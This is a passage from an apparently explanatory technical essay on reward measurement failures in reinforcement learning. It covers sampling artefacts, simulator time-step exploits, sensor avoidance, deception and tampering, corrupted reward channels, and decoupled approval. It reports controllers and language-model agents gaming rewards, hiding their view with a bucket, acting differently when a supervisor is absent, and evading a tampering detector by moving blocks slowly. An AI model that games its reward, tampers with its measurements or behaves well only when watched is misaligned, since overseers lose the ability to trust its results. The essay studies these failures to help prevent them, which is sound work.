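In each period, $y$ rises to 2 at the midpoint and returns to 0 by the next reading, so every sample is 0. The average of $y^2$ over a period is 1.5. The measured reward is therefore 1 at every step, the formula's maximum, while the time-averaged reward is $1 - 1.5 = -0.5$.

A learner limited to a constant push gets a measured reward of $u$, so it chooses $u = 1$. The time-averaged reward is $u - 1.5u^2$, which peaks at 1/6 when $u = 1/3$. At $u = 1$, the time-averaged reward is $-0.5$, lower than the 0 from switching the motor off, even though the measured reward is at its maximum.

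Varying the push from one period to the next doesn't improve the result. Any constant push that lasts exactly one period returns the mechanism to its starting state, so the best push is 1/3 in every period. Acting twice per period would be better. A push of 1/4 for half a period brings the mechanism to rest at a deflection of 1/2, and a push of 1/2 then holds it there without oscillation, which gives a reward of 1/4.

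The example depends on the control period matching the period of the plant's swing, but the match needn't be exact if episodes are short. If the control period is 1 per cent longer than a swing, the samples trace a slow copy of the oscillation, taking 100 readings to rise from 0 to 2 and return. Over an episode of 100 steps, the measured reward for $u = 1$ averages $-0.5$, so the artefact disappears. Over an episode of 10 steps, the readings stay below 0.2 and the measured reward averages 0.99.

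Friction has a similar effect. With light damping, each swing is about 6 per cent smaller than the one before. If the sensor is still read once per swing, the samples drift upwards from 0 towards $u$, reaching half of $u$ after 11 periods. In a ten-step episode, a push of 1 still has a measured reward of about 0.90 but a time-averaged reward of about $-0.28$, and the learner still chooses the full push in episodes of up to about 40 steps. In a long enough episode the oscillation dies out, $y$ settles at $u$, and a push of 1/2 maximises both the measured and the true reward. With any damping, the artefact therefore occurs only in episodes below a certain length, which depends on how lightly damped the plant is.

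These coincidences would be too rare to worry about if the frequency of the motion were always fixed, but many machines can vary it by changing the speed of a motor or the stride of a gait. A learning algorithm tries many frequencies and keeps the ones that score well. If one of them lines up with the sampling clock and scores higher as a result, training will favour it.

### Pathological sampling

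Control theorists call an interval like the one above *pathological sampling*, and they usually credit the classical result about it to a 1963 paper by Kalman, Ho and Narendra. Yang, Wang and Wang (2022), in *Controllability of Networked Sampled-data Systems*, give the condition in its textbook form. Each natural motion of a linear plant has an eigenvalue, a complex number whose real part is the rate of growth or decay and whose imaginary part is the rate of oscillation. Sampling with period $h$ is pathological if two eigenvalues $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ satisfy

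$$\lambda_1 - \lambda_2 = \frac{2k\pi}{h}\,i \qquad \text{for some } k = \pm 1, \pm 2, \dots$$

The oscillator has eigenvalues $i\omega$ and $-i\omega$, which differ by $2i\omega$. When $\omega T = 2\pi$, this difference equals $4\pi i/T$, which meets the condition with $k = 2$.

Pathological sampling can destroy *controllability*, the ability to drive the plant from any state to any other. The oscillator is controllable in continuous time, but from one sampling instant to the next its equation is $x(n+1) = x(n)$, because the effect of the action cancels out over the swing. *Questions of controllability and observability for nonuniformly sampled discrete systems* (2010) notes that sampling can also remove observability. The oscillator loses observability too, because the readings repeat the same value of $y$ forever and the speed cannot be determined from them. Observability and the weaker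 property of detectability therefore depend on when the sensors are read as well as on what they measure.

Pathological sampling differs from a sampling artefact in the reward. If the interval is halved, so that $\omega T = \pi$, the condition still holds, with $k = 1$, and the controller can't change the mechanism's speed at the sampling instants. But with $u = 1$ the readings alternate between 2 and 0, so the oscillation shows up in the reward, and is even exaggerated. The interval that was 1 per cent too long isn't pathological, but it hid the oscillation for ten steps.

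This problem doesn't arise in plants that don't oscillate. The temperatures of two heated rooms, for example, approach their final values without oscillating, so the eigenvalues are real and can't differ by an imaginary number. Yang and colleagues study networks of identical parts that pass sampled signals to one another. They find that suitable connections can restore the controllability that the individual parts lose through sampling, but that a simple chain or star can't.

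A better model of the plant doesn't necessarily help if it comes from the same samples. *Optimal-PhiBE* (2025), a paper on learning in continuous time from discrete data, points out that infinitely many continuous-time plants can produce the same transitions from one sample to the next. For the oscillator, the samples fit a plant that swings once per period, one that swings twice, and one that doesn't respond to the motor at all. An engineer who fitted the last of these would predict every future reading correctly.

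### Time steps in simulators

A simulator computes the plant's state only at instants one time step apart and has to approximate what happens in between. The simplest approximation, the *Euler method*, assumes that the current rate of change stays constant for the whole step. Kaynama and colleagues say that engineers use it in most practical cases to turn a continuous model into a discrete one.

On an undamped oscillator, the Euler method creates energy. If the motor is off and the time step is $\delta$, every step multiplies the size of the oscillation by

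$$\sqrt{1 + (\omega\delta)^2}.$$

At $\omega\delta = 0.1$, or about 63 steps per swing, the oscillation grows by 37 per cent per swing with nothing driving it. At $\omega\delta = 1$, it grows by 41 per cent per step. Fast movements therefore gain far more energy this way than slow ones, and a body that could twitch fast enough might convert that energy into speed.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts from researchers who ran evolutionary algorithms, which copy and vary a population of designs and favour those with the highest scores. These algorithms are not reinforcement learning, but they also tend to raise whatever score the researchers choose. In one account, Karl Sims was evolving simulated creatures to swim. His simulator used a simple Euler method, which worked well for typical motion but accumulated errors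 when bodies moved fast. Some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts quickly, which drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

Sims also tried to evolve jumping, but an error in the collision code let creatures fly into the air by knocking the corners of two of their own body parts together in a certain way. The account doesn't link this error to the size of the time step. After he patched both faults, the creatures evolved ways of moving that obeyed the simulated physics.

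Nick Cheney and colleagues found a clearer case of a time-step exploit when they evolved soft robots made of small cells. To save computing time, their simulator used short time steps for robots with many cells and longer ones for robots with few. The robots evolved to have only a handful of cells, which made the steps long enough for the lowest cells to sink into the ground before the simulator detected a collision. The simulator then pushed the cells back up, and the robots used these repeated pushes to vibrate across the floor.

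A cell moving downwards at 1 metre per second can sink 1 millimetre into the ground in a 1-millisecond step, and 10 millimetres in a 10-millisecond step. If the corrective force is proportional to depth, like a spring's, the energy it returns is proportional to the square of the depth, so a step ten times as long can give the robot a hundred times as much energy. The researchers fixed the problem by increasing the damping on contact with the ground, raising the minimum size of a robot, and changing how the time step was calculated.

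In these cases the score correctly measured how the simulated body moved, and the error was in the simulated plant. A reinforcement-learning controller in the same simulator would have been exposed to the same errors and rewarded for the same speed, so the same mechanism applies to it. Cheney's robots triggered the errors by changing their bodies in ways that lengthened the time step. That method is less available to most learned controllers, because their bodies are fixed.

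### How the time step changes the task

Even with a perfect simulator and a slow, well-behaved plant, the time step affects what a controller learns, because engineers usually set the discount factor and the rewards per step. As a rule of thumb, a controller with discount factor $\gamma$ looks about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps ahead. Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019), in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization*, convert this into physical time. If a step lasts $\delta t$ seconds, the horizon is about

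$$\frac{\delta t}{1-\gamma} \text{ seconds.}$$

A discount of 0.99 per step gives a controller a planning horizon of about 10 seconds when steps last 100 milliseconds, and about 1 second when they last 10 milliseconds. An accident 5 seconds away counts for about 60 per cent of its full value in the slower loop and less than 1 per cent in the faster one. An engineer who speeds up the controller to make it safer, but leaves the discount unchanged, therefore also makes it give little weight to accidents several seconds away that it could have avoided.

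Designers can fix this by choosing a discount $\gamma$ per second, using $\gamma^{\delta t}$ for each step of $\delta t$ seconds, and multiplying each reward by $\delta t$. With 10-millisecond steps, a 10-second horizon requires a discount of about 0.999 per step.

Scaling per-step penalties by the length of the step matters most when a reward also includes one-off events. Suppose a robot loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal 4 seconds away, and 50 points if it crashes, which also ends the episode. With 100-millisecond steps, the trip takes 40 steps and loses at most 40 points, so it is better than crashing. With 10-millisecond steps, the trip takes 400 steps and loses about 98 points even with a discount of 0.99 per step, so the robot does best by crashing immediately. Multiplying the per-step penalty by the length of the step, while leaving the crash penalty unchanged, makes the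 trip the better choice in both cases.

A reward given only once can also distort comparisons between time steps. *Policy Gradient for Continuous-Time Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) reports that trained controllers scored slightly higher at a larger time step. It attributes the increase to a terminal reward that was proportional to the step, rather than to better control.

A horizon counted in steps causes similar trouble in controllers that plan ahead. Osinenko and Dobriborsci (2021), in *Effects of sampling and horizon in predictive reinforcement learning*, simulated a wheeled robot that had to park at a given spot and angle, using three planning controllers, two of which included a learned component. The cost was lowest at an intermediate sampling time. With very short intervals, a fixed number of planning steps covered too little of the future, and with long ones, errors in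 the robot's predictions became the main problem. With a five-step horizon, all three controllers parked the robot successfully in every trial.

Episode time limits are another place where physical time can slip out of the reward. A limit of 1,000 steps is 10 seconds at one step length and 100 seconds at another, and whatever the controller sets in motion just before the end goes unmeasured. A short limit also favours gains that can happen only once. Before his swimming experiments, Sims had scored creatures on land by their average speed over ten simulated seconds. They evolved into tall, rigid towers that simply fell over, some of them turning somersaults to keep going. One fall is a respectable distance when the average covers ten seconds, and would be worth a tenth as much over a hundred. (Sims's own fix was to let each creature settle before he began measuring.)

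Sensor delay creates a smaller gap of the same kind. If a reading arrives 0.3 seconds late and the control period is 50 milliseconds, each reward describes the plant as it was six steps earlier, and the last six steps of an episode are never counted. If the reward credits an action immediately but penalizes it through a delayed reading, discounting also shrinks the penalty relative to the credit. A six-step delay reduces the penalty by 6 per cent at a discount factor of 0.99 and by 98 per cent at 0.5.

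### What trained controllers have done

Most research on time steps in reinforcement learning concerns a different failure, in which the controller learns poorly and scores badly. Tallec and colleagues show why this happens to Q-learning when the steps are very short. Q-learning compares actions by the return that follows each one. If pushing left is better than pushing right by 1 point per second, then doing so for one 10-millisecond step gains only 0.01 points. The errors in a neural network's estimates don't shrink with the step, so when the step is short enough, they exceed the difference and the ranking of actions becomes guesswork. Exploring through occasional random actions also stops working, because many brief pushes in random directions average out. Tallec and colleagues prove that in the limit of continuous time, the Q-function contains no information about which action is better.

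Their remedy is to learn the difference between actions separately, divided by the length of the step so that it doesn't vanish. They compared this with the standard Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient algorithm on five simulated control tasks, after adjusting the discount factor so that neither method was short-sighted. As steps got shorter, the standard algorithm got worse on two tasks, a four-legged walker and a running robot, Half-Cheetah, and became more erratic on a third. The new method held up reasonably well on three tasks. It was not clearly independent of the time step on Half-Cheetah, and the remaining task was too noisy to interpret.

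*Deterministic Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Time and State* (2025) still describes many algorithms as highly sensitive to the step size. Other recent work seeks guarantees that hold as the step shrinks. A properly scaled discount factor approaches 1 as steps get shorter, which undermines the usual proof that Q-learning converges. *PhiBE-Q-Learning* (2026) addresses this by establishing convergence results that don't deteriorate with the step for plants subject to random disturbances. *Frequency-Uniform Log-Regret Reinforcement Learning for Diffusions* (2026) studies regret, the reward lost while learning. If a bound on regret grows with the number of decisions, it grows without limit as a machine decides more often, even if the machine runs for the same length of time.

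All this concerns whether a controller can learn with short steps. There is little direct evidence on whether a controller trained with long steps learns to exploit the gaps between readings. The oscillator shows that the behaviour that maximises a sampled reward can be bad between samples, and evolved bodies have exploited time steps in simulators. But there seems to be no well-documented case, physical or simulated, of a reinforcement-learning controller that learned to behave badly between readings of its reward.

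The absence of such a case proves little, because an experimenter who scores a controller at the same instants used in training would record the exploit as a success. Running the trained controller at a different time step is a better check, since an exploit that depends on the training time step should then work less well. *Policy Gradient for Continuous-Time Robust Markov Decision Processes* varied the time step at test time for other reasons and found little difference, apart from the effect of the terminal reward. This is weak evidence that those controllers did not rely on such an exploit in those tasks.

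### Measuring between the instants

Taking more readings for the reward within each control period is usually better than shortening the period, which brings back the learning problems that Tallec and colleagues describe. A simulator often computes several physics steps per action anyway, and the program can add up the reward over all of them. On a real machine, a separate circuit can sample the sensor quickly and pass on a total once per control period.

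The oscillator needs only a few extra readings. With $u = 1$, three evenly spaced readings per swing give deflections of 0, 1.5 and 1.5, and the mean of their squares is exactly 1.5. The table compares this sampling scheme with some alternatives. In each row, the learner picks the best constant push according to the reward it is given, and the last column shows that push's true value.

| Deflection penalty based on | Penalty at $u = 1$ | Push chosen | Time-averaged reward |
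|---|---|---|---|
| One reading per swing, always at the same point | 0 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Square of the average deflection | 1 | 1/2 | 0.125 |
| Square of the peak deflection | 4 | 1/8 | 0.102 |
| Two evenly spaced readings per swing | 2 | 1/4 | 0.156 |
| Three evenly spaced readings per swing | 1.5 | 1/3 | 0.167 |
| One reading per swing at a random moment | 1.5 on average | 1/3 | 0.167 |

The mistake in the second row is easy to make because engineers routinely smooth a signal before sampling it to prevent aliasing. That is good practice for steering. For the reward, however, smoothing removes the oscillation that the penalty was supposed to discourage, so the squaring has to come before the averaging.

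Using the peak as a stand-in for the average has the opposite fault, making the controller too cautious. The peak is the right measurement when the designers care about a limit, such as the deflection at which the spring breaks. A peak recorder also picks up every burst of electrical noise, so it may need its own filtering.

Taking each reading at a random time is among the easiest fixes, because it requires no extra measurements. Any single reading may be far from the average, so learning is slower, but the errors cancel out over many steps. The controller must not be able to predict when the reading will come, or it could move into a good position for that moment.

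Control theory also uses irregular sampling, but for a different purpose. Yang and colleagues cite a method that preserves controllability by adding a single step of unequal length to otherwise regular sampling. *Questions of controllability and observability for nonuniformly sampled discrete systems* develops ways of choosing the sampling instants to improve both controllability and observability. For an engineer with a good model, one well-timed reading of the oscillator may be enough to work out the whole motion. It does much less for a reward, because one irregularly timed reading among a hundred regular ones contributes a hundredth of the total, and the learner could accept that loss and keep behaving the same way.

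When extra readings are impossible, for example because the sensor is slow or each measurement is expensive, a safety margin can cover the gaps. If the state can't move faster than $M$, it can't move further than $M\delta$ between samples $\delta$ apart. Kaynama and colleagues prove that if every sample lies inside the safe region by at least $M\delta$, the plant stays safe between the samples too. A robot arm that moves at up to 0.5 metres per second, with a reading every 0.1 seconds, needs a margin of 5 centimetres. The engineer would therefore apply the reward's collision penalty whenever a reading puts the arm within 5 centimetres of an obstacle.

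Half the margin is enough when checking a record afterwards. Every moment in the interval is within 0.05 seconds of one of the two readings, so an arm that was more than 2.5 centimetres from the obstacle at both can't have touched it in between. A controller choosing its next action has only the earlier reading, so it needs the full 5 centimetres.

The margin also shows when a sampling interval is too long to be useful. With $u = 1$, the oscillator's top speed is $2\pi/T$, so one reading per swing requires a margin of $2\pi$, or about 6.3, even though the deflection never exceeds 2. Reducing the margin to 0.1 would take 63 readings per swing.

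The same idea works for controllers that learn. In *Safe Barrier-Constrained Control of Uncertain Systems via Event-triggered Learning*, Lederer, Begzadić and colleagues (2024) combine a model learned from data with a safety filter, a program that changes a proposed action only as much as needed to keep the plant inside a safe region. Their basic guarantee assumes that the filter can revise the action at every instant. A digital controller has to hold each action between samples, so they tighten the filter's constraint by an amount that depends on the sampling time. They test the method on a simulated adaptive cruise control.

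These margins reduce performance somewhat, because the plant has to avoid some safe places. They also depend on $M$ being a real limit. If an engineer takes $M$ from the speeds in old recordings, a newly trained controller may well move the plant faster than it moved in those recordings.

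## Avoiding a sensor, deceiving it and altering it

Room B went cold while the thermometer in room A worked correctly, and the mechanism on its spring swung back and forth between accurate readings. In both cases the controller did not tamper with the sensor. A controller that can move objects, reach its own sensors or write to its own log has other ways to score well, and some of them take much less effort.

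In the two-room building, the measured cost was the squared error on room A's thermometer plus 3.2 for every kilowatt. Suppose room A's heater is now on wheels and the controller can choose where to park it. Right beside the thermometer, each kilowatt warms the air around the instrument by 80 °C and the rest of the room by the usual 8 °C. A fifth of a kilowatt then brings the reading to 20.98 °C but the rest of the room to only 6.6 °C. If the controller can also write to the file that holds the readings, it can enter 21 and switch both heaters off.

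| What the controller does | Electricity | Measured cost | Cost to the occupants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heats both rooms | 3.95 kW | 12.68 | 12.72 |
| Leaves room B cold | 1.975 kW | 6.36 | 262.36 |
| Parks the heater beside the thermometer | 0.20 kW | 0.64 | 464.06 |
| Writes 21 in the record | 0 kW | 0 | 512 |

Leaving room B cold *avoids* the sensor. The harm happens where there is no sensor, and the thermometer's readings of room A are accurate. Parking the heater beside the thermometer *deceives* it. The thermometer still correctly measures the air touching it, but the controller has heated that air so that it no longer represents the room. Writing 21 in the record *alters* the measuring system, which includes the sensor, its record and the reward code, and only altering counts as *tampering* in the strict sense.

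The distinction is useful because each problem needs a different fix. A thermometer in room B stops the avoidance. It doesn't solve the problem of the heater on wheels, which requires adding a second thermometer at the far end of room A or bolting the heater to the wall. Extra thermometers don't help if the controller can write to the file that stores all their readings.

### Where the line blurs

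In the notation used so far, avoiding, deceiving and altering a sensor all change the state $s$, and none of them changes the sensor function $h$. This holds for altering because $s$ covers everything about the plant that affects what happens next, including the thermometer's calibration and the contents of the log. If a shifted calibration makes the thermometer read 21, the plant has entered a different state, which $h$ maps to 21.

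So the designers have to draw the distinction, because the mathematics doesn't supply it. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) do this by identifying the features of the state that matter to the task and asking how far the relation between those features and the sensor's reading may vary. A robot that turns its head changes the relation between the room and the camera image, which is acceptable. A robot that holds a picture in front of the camera pushes that relation outside its intended range, even though the camera still records exactly what is in front of it. Everitt and colleagues call this input tampering, so their use of "tampering" is broader and includes deception.

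Amodei and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot, rewarded for not seeing any mess, that closes its eyes. Suppose its eyes are a camera with a shutter. Staring at a clean corner is avoidance. Closing the shutter could count as altering, since the camera no longer records the room, or as avoiding, since the designers gave the robot the shutter to use. The label matters little, because the reward depends on the number of dirty spots in the image, which is zero in both cases. Giving no credit for any patch of floor that the camera hasn't recorded recently would fix both.

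The robot steers by the same camera that determines its reward. With the shutter closed, it bumps into furniture and can't find its charger, so it has a reason to keep the shutter open. Everitt and colleagues point out that this reason disappears when the reward comes from a separate sensor. If the reward camera hangs from the ceiling, the robot can cover it and still steer just as well.

The 2017 grasping robot that held its hand between the camera and the object was arguably both deceiving and altering. The movement fits deception because the camera recorded the scene faithfully. It also fits altering because people's judgements of those pictures trained the reward model, so each mistaken judgement changed the formula $g$. The 2019 classification counts influence over how a reward function learns as a form of altering.

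The heater beside the thermometer is no longer a failure if the occupants sit next to the thermometer all day. The heater's position and the reading are unchanged, but the reading now reflects what the designers cared about. The definition of the failure therefore has to include the designers' intentions.

Whether a controller avoids, deceives or alters a sensor does not depend on its intentions. A robot that coats its lens with dust while sweeping gets the same useless picture as one that smears the lens to hide the dirt. Everitt and colleagues say that a controller has an *instrumental goal* to cause an event if it can cause the event and doing so raises its measured reward, which requires no particular state of mind. Intention, or something like it, matters for predicting what happens after a repair. If the controller moved the heater beside the thermometer through random exploration and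 training reinforced the behavior, bolting the heater to the wall solves the problem until further training produces another exploit. A controller that plans how to reach a reading of 21 may switch to another method immediately.

### Corrupted rewards

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, leave aside how a reading comes to be wrong and ask what any learner could do about it. In their model, each state has a true reward $R(s)$ between 0 and 1, and the learner receives

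$$\hat R(s) = C_s(R(s)),$$

where $C_s$ is the *corruption function* for that state. Wherever the sensor works, $C_s$ returns the true reward unchanged. In one of their examples, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, so the corruption function for the shower returns 1 whatever the true reward is. The circling boat fits the model too, with a high measured reward in the lagoon and a true reward of 0. Avoiding, deceiving and altering all look alike here.

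They measure failure by *regret*, the true reward that a controller loses compared with the best policy for someone who knows the true rewards. If the learner has no prior knowledge of $R$ or $C$, so that any combination is possible, then for every learner there is some world in which its regret is at least half the largest regret that any policy could have in any world.

The proof pairs each world with a mirror image. In the mirror world, the true reward of each state is $1 - R(s)$, and the corruption functions are flipped to match, so that every measured reward is the same as in the original. The learner gets identical readings in both worlds and so behaves identically. If it collects a total true reward of $G$ over $t$ steps in the original, it collects $t - G$ in the mirror. Let $M$ and $m$ be the best and worst totals possible in the original. The best total in the mirror is then $t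 - m$, and the two regrets add up to

$$(M - G) + \big[(t - m) - (t - G)\big] = M - m.$$

The regrets in the two worlds add up to the difference between the best and worst possible totals, so at least one regret must be half that difference or more. If the best possible total over 100 steps is 90 and the worst is 10, the regrets sum to 80, and the learner loses at least 40 in one of the worlds. A robot that leaves the shower to bake cakes does well if the shower's reward is corrupt, but badly if the cakes' reward is corrupt. Further training can't show which world the robot is in, for much the same reason that training records alone can't reveal exploitation.

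Designers usually know something, so Everitt and colleagues add generous assumptions: only a few states are corrupt, the controller can't get trapped, it can stay in any state, and plenty of states have a high true reward. A learner that maximises measured reward can still do nearly as badly as possible. More surprisingly, a learner that treats measured reward purely as evidence and tries to maximise the true reward can do so too. After visiting every state, it settles on the one that looks best on the evidence, but the same readings could come from a world in which that state is corrupt. With ten suspect states, either learner can lose 0.9 of a possible 1 at every step.

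They also ran Q-learning on a grid of 25 tiles. Empty tiles gave a reward of 0.1, one goal tile gave 0.9, and one corrupt tile had a measured reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. After a million steps, averaged over 100 runs, the learner's measured reward was 0.923 and its true reward was 0.0085. Standing still on any empty tile would have given more than ten times as much true reward. Using four goal tiles instead of one made almost no difference.

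An ordinary reinforcement learner learns what a state is worth only by being in it, so nothing contradicts a faulty reading there. *Decoupled* learning solves this by letting a controller in one state receive a report about another. For example, a person in the kitchen can tell the robot what standing in the shower is really worth.

Suppose that at most one of two states is corrupt, and that an ordinary learner reads 0 in the first and 1 in the second. The true values could be 0 and 1, or 0 and 0 if the second reading is false, or 1 and 1 if the first is. If each state instead provides a report on both states, and both reports give 0 and 1, those must be the true values, because any others would require both states to be corrupt.

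If at most $q$ states are corrupt, the true reward of a state is recoverable when reports on it come from at least one state known to be safe, or from more than $2q$ different states. With three corrupt states, seven reports are enough, because at least four are correct and agree, which makes them a majority. This assumes that corruption depends on where the controller is when it gets the report, which is reasonable for a short-circuited sensor but not for a supervisor who is wrong about showers and gives the same wrong answer in every room.

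### Tomatoes and a bucket

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a set of small test worlds, each with a measured reward and a separate score for the true objective that the learner never receives. In one of them, a controller waters tomato plants by walking over them. Each watered plant has a 3 per cent chance of drying out at every step, so if left unattended it has only about a 5 per cent chance of staying wet through a 100-step episode. The hidden score counts the plants that are actually watered, but the reward counts every plant that looks watered to the controller. If the controller steps onto a square that holds a bucket, the bucket covers its head and every plant looks watered until it leaves the square.

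Leike and colleagues trained two learning algorithms based on neural networks, A2C, which learns from the behaviour of its current policy, and Rainbow, which builds on Q-learning. They ran each algorithm 20 times for a million steps and discarded the worst quarter of the runs, so the results describe training that worked. Both algorithms learned to collect a high measured reward by modifying their observations instead of watering the tomatoes, and did poorly on the hidden score.

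Leike and colleagues themselves raise an obvious objection, that the controller has no way to distinguish a square that holds a bucket from one that holds the switch for a sprinkler that waters the whole garden. The two gardens produce the same readings, much like the mirrored worlds in the proof, and a controller that avoided the square would do needlessly badly in the garden with the sprinkler. The learner is therefore not to blame, but the tomatoes in the garden with the bucket still go unwatered.

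Another of these worlds tests avoidance. A supervisor is present in half of the episodes, and the controller can tell which ones. A short path to the goal crosses a square where the controller loses 30 points if the supervisor is present, but the hidden score subtracts the 30 points every time. A2C and Rainbow both learned to take the short path when the supervisor was absent.

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tested four language models in text versions of the same worlds, giving them the grid and a list of possible moves but no explanation of the task. In the tomato world, GPT-5-mini averaged 13.26 on measured reward and 3.41 on the hidden score. Qwen3-235B-Instruct averaged 5.01 on both, which suggests that it stayed out of the bucket. The gap is consistent with exploiting the observations, as they say, but a model that wandered into the bucket without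 knowing the task would also produce a gap.

Çağatan and Zhao's training runs are more informative, although they didn't include the tomatoes. The runs used reinforcement learning to train smaller Qwen models in the world with the supervisor. Before training, these models scored badly and showed no such gap between measured reward and hidden score. Two of the three training runs with a 7-billion-parameter model ended with a measured reward of about 25 and a hidden score of about 10. A 14-billion-parameter model reached a measured reward of about 40 and a hidden score of about 25, in a run that stopped before training had fully converged.

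One would expect a gap of 15 from a model that takes the shortcut in every unsupervised episode, since the 30-point penalty is then missing half the time. If the rewards are the same as in the 2017 version, the goal is worth 50, so a model that took the shortcut every time couldn't average more than 35. To reach its higher total of 40, the larger model must have avoided the square in most of the supervised episodes, so it had apparently learned when the penalty applied.

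### Would a capable controller tamper?

A bucket one square away is easy to find by accident. The concern about more capable controllers is that they would find, and use, ways of tampering that nobody could stumble on. Ring and Orseau made the argument in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), using an imaginary device called a *delusion box*, which lets a controller rewrite its own observations. Leike and colleagues summarise the result as showing that any reinforcement-learning agent is vulnerable. The argument needs roughly these premises:

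1. The controller's actions can affect the sensor, its record or the reward code.
2. Some such action would bring in more measured reward than doing the task, even after counting any reward it costs later.
3. The controller is able to find that action.
4. The controller chooses whatever actions lead to the most measured reward.

If all of these hold, the controller tampers.

Most physical robots can, at least in principle, act on the system that measures their performance, because their sensors and computers are objects in the same world as their arms. In simulation, this is often impossible because the reward is stored in memory that the simulated body can't touch, but bugs can sometimes give access to it. Everitt and colleagues mention that in some versions of Super Mario, a particular sequence of moves makes the game run arbitrary code, which a capable player could use to set its own score.

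When tampering is possible, it usually raises the reward, because few tasks keep the reward at its maximum all the time. In a small example from the 2019 paper, a controller earns a point for each diamond in a goal area and loses a point for each rock, but stepping on a certain square makes each rock add a point instead. The policy with the highest measured reward steps on that square and then collects both rocks and diamonds. Everitt and colleagues think that most current controllers aren't capable of serious tampering. But people can see how these tricks would raise the reward, so there is no reason in principle why an advanced learner couldn't see this too.

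Most of the disagreement is about whether the controller chooses actions to increase measured reward. Everitt and colleagues assume that it does, since they define a reinforcement-learning agent as anything that optimises a reward signal. They conclude only that such an agent "may" have an instrumental goal to tamper.

The usual reply is that training selects behaviour and need not produce a system that wants reward. The reward goes to the program that adjusts the controller, and the controller may never receive it. The line follower at Évora ended up with a table of sixteen numbers, and it would keep following the line if someone deleted the reward code. Training strengthens an action only when the controller has tried it and the reward has gone up. If the controller never wrote to the log during training, no update directly strengthened that action, however much it would have raised the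 reward.

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) give this reply some technical support in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*. They ask how to tell from a learning algorithm's code which function, if any, it optimises. Two versions of one of their algorithms received the same feedback and differed in a single correction term, yet they converged to different behaviour. So the feedback alone doesn't determine what the finished controller will do.

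The reply seems right about tampering that takes a long and unlikely sequence of actions, at least for simple controllers. It doesn't hold when exploration finds the exploit by chance. A2C and Rainbow both used the bucket, though nothing in their design represents a wish for reward. The reply also doesn't apply to a controller that predicts the measured reward of various plans and carries out the plan with the highest prediction. If its model of the plant includes the log file, such a controller can predict that writing to the file would raise the measured reward without ever having tried it.

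Large learned systems fall somewhere in between, because they may have learned to reason about how they are scored without anyone designing them to. How far the reply holds for such a system depends on whether it uses that ability when choosing actions.

### Decoupled approval

Uesato and colleagues propose a remedy, *decoupled approval*, that doesn't depend on knowing the controller's goal. In ordinary training, the score that follows an action strengthens or weakens that same action, so if the action corrupted the score, training rewards the corruption. Decoupled approval breaks the link between the action taken and the action that the score reinforces.

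In their method, the score is a supervisor's approval of an action, given with the action's long-term consequences in mind. Training can then set the discount factor to 0, so the controller gains nothing by moving into a position from which it could tamper later. At each step, the method draws two actions independently from the controller's policy. The controller carries out one and the supervisor scores the other. Training adjusts only the probability of the scored action.

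Suppose a controller works half the time and tampers half the time. The supervisor scores working at 1 and tampering at 0, but tampering adds 10 to whatever score arrives next. Ordinary training therefore favors tampering, which gets 10 while working gets 1. With decoupling, the extra 10 arrives in half of all steps, regardless of which action the supervisor is scoring. Working then averages 6 and tampering 5, the same difference of 1 as if tampering could not change the scores.

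For a policy $\pi$ with parameters $\theta$, write $\delta(k)$ for the approval of the queried action $k$, and $c$ for the amount that tampering adds. The average update is proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(k) + c)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi(k)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(k)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi(k)\big] + \mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi(k)\big].$$

The last factor is always zero because the probabilities of all the actions add up to 1, so the tampering term averages to zero. Splitting that term into two factors is valid only because $c$ depends on the action carried out and $k$ is drawn independently of that action.

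Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated three-dimensional world where an avatar collects apples. The world stores each score as the distance between two blocks, and the avatar can push or throw the blocks. The team counted an episode as tampering if the stored score was ever off by more than 10.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
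| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Reward that the avatar can't touch | 6% | 14.8 |

The last row shows roughly how often an avatar disturbs the blocks when it has nothing to gain, and the better of the two decoupled methods matched that rate. Much of the improvement came from approval alone. Avatars trained on ordinary approval tampered when the blocks lay on their way to the apples, but they didn't seek the blocks out. Decoupling then removed between half and two thirds of the remaining tampering.

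In an earlier test, the detector caught every episode of tampering by a controller that had played no part in its training. But a new controller trained against the detector learned to move each block a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46 per cent of episodes.

Most of these results come from two training runs per method. The supervisor was a neural network that had already learned the task from the true rewards, so it could score any action accurately and without tiring. Training took about 100 million steps. A human supervisor would have to score far fewer actions, and would have to judge what would have happened if the robot had acted differently.

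The guarantee also assumes that tampering shifts all scores equally, whatever the question, and Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that many realistic kinds of corruption don't do this. If the 10 points in the example were added only to scores for tampering, tampering would average 5 and working 1, and the method would teach the controller to tamper. Decoupling also doesn't prevent avoidance. A supervisor who pays the electricity bill and knows nothing about the temperature in room B will approve of leaving the heater there off.

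## Why stronger training finds the gaps in a reward

A gap between the measured reward and the true objective does no harm until training finds it, and most gaps are harder to find than the bucket in the tomato garden. Whether a gap exists depends on the reward and the set of possible policies, and the mathematics of this is fairly complete. The chance that training finds the gap also depends on how capable the controller is, and most of the evidence on that comes from one set of simulated experiments.

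### Rewards that rank policies in opposite orders

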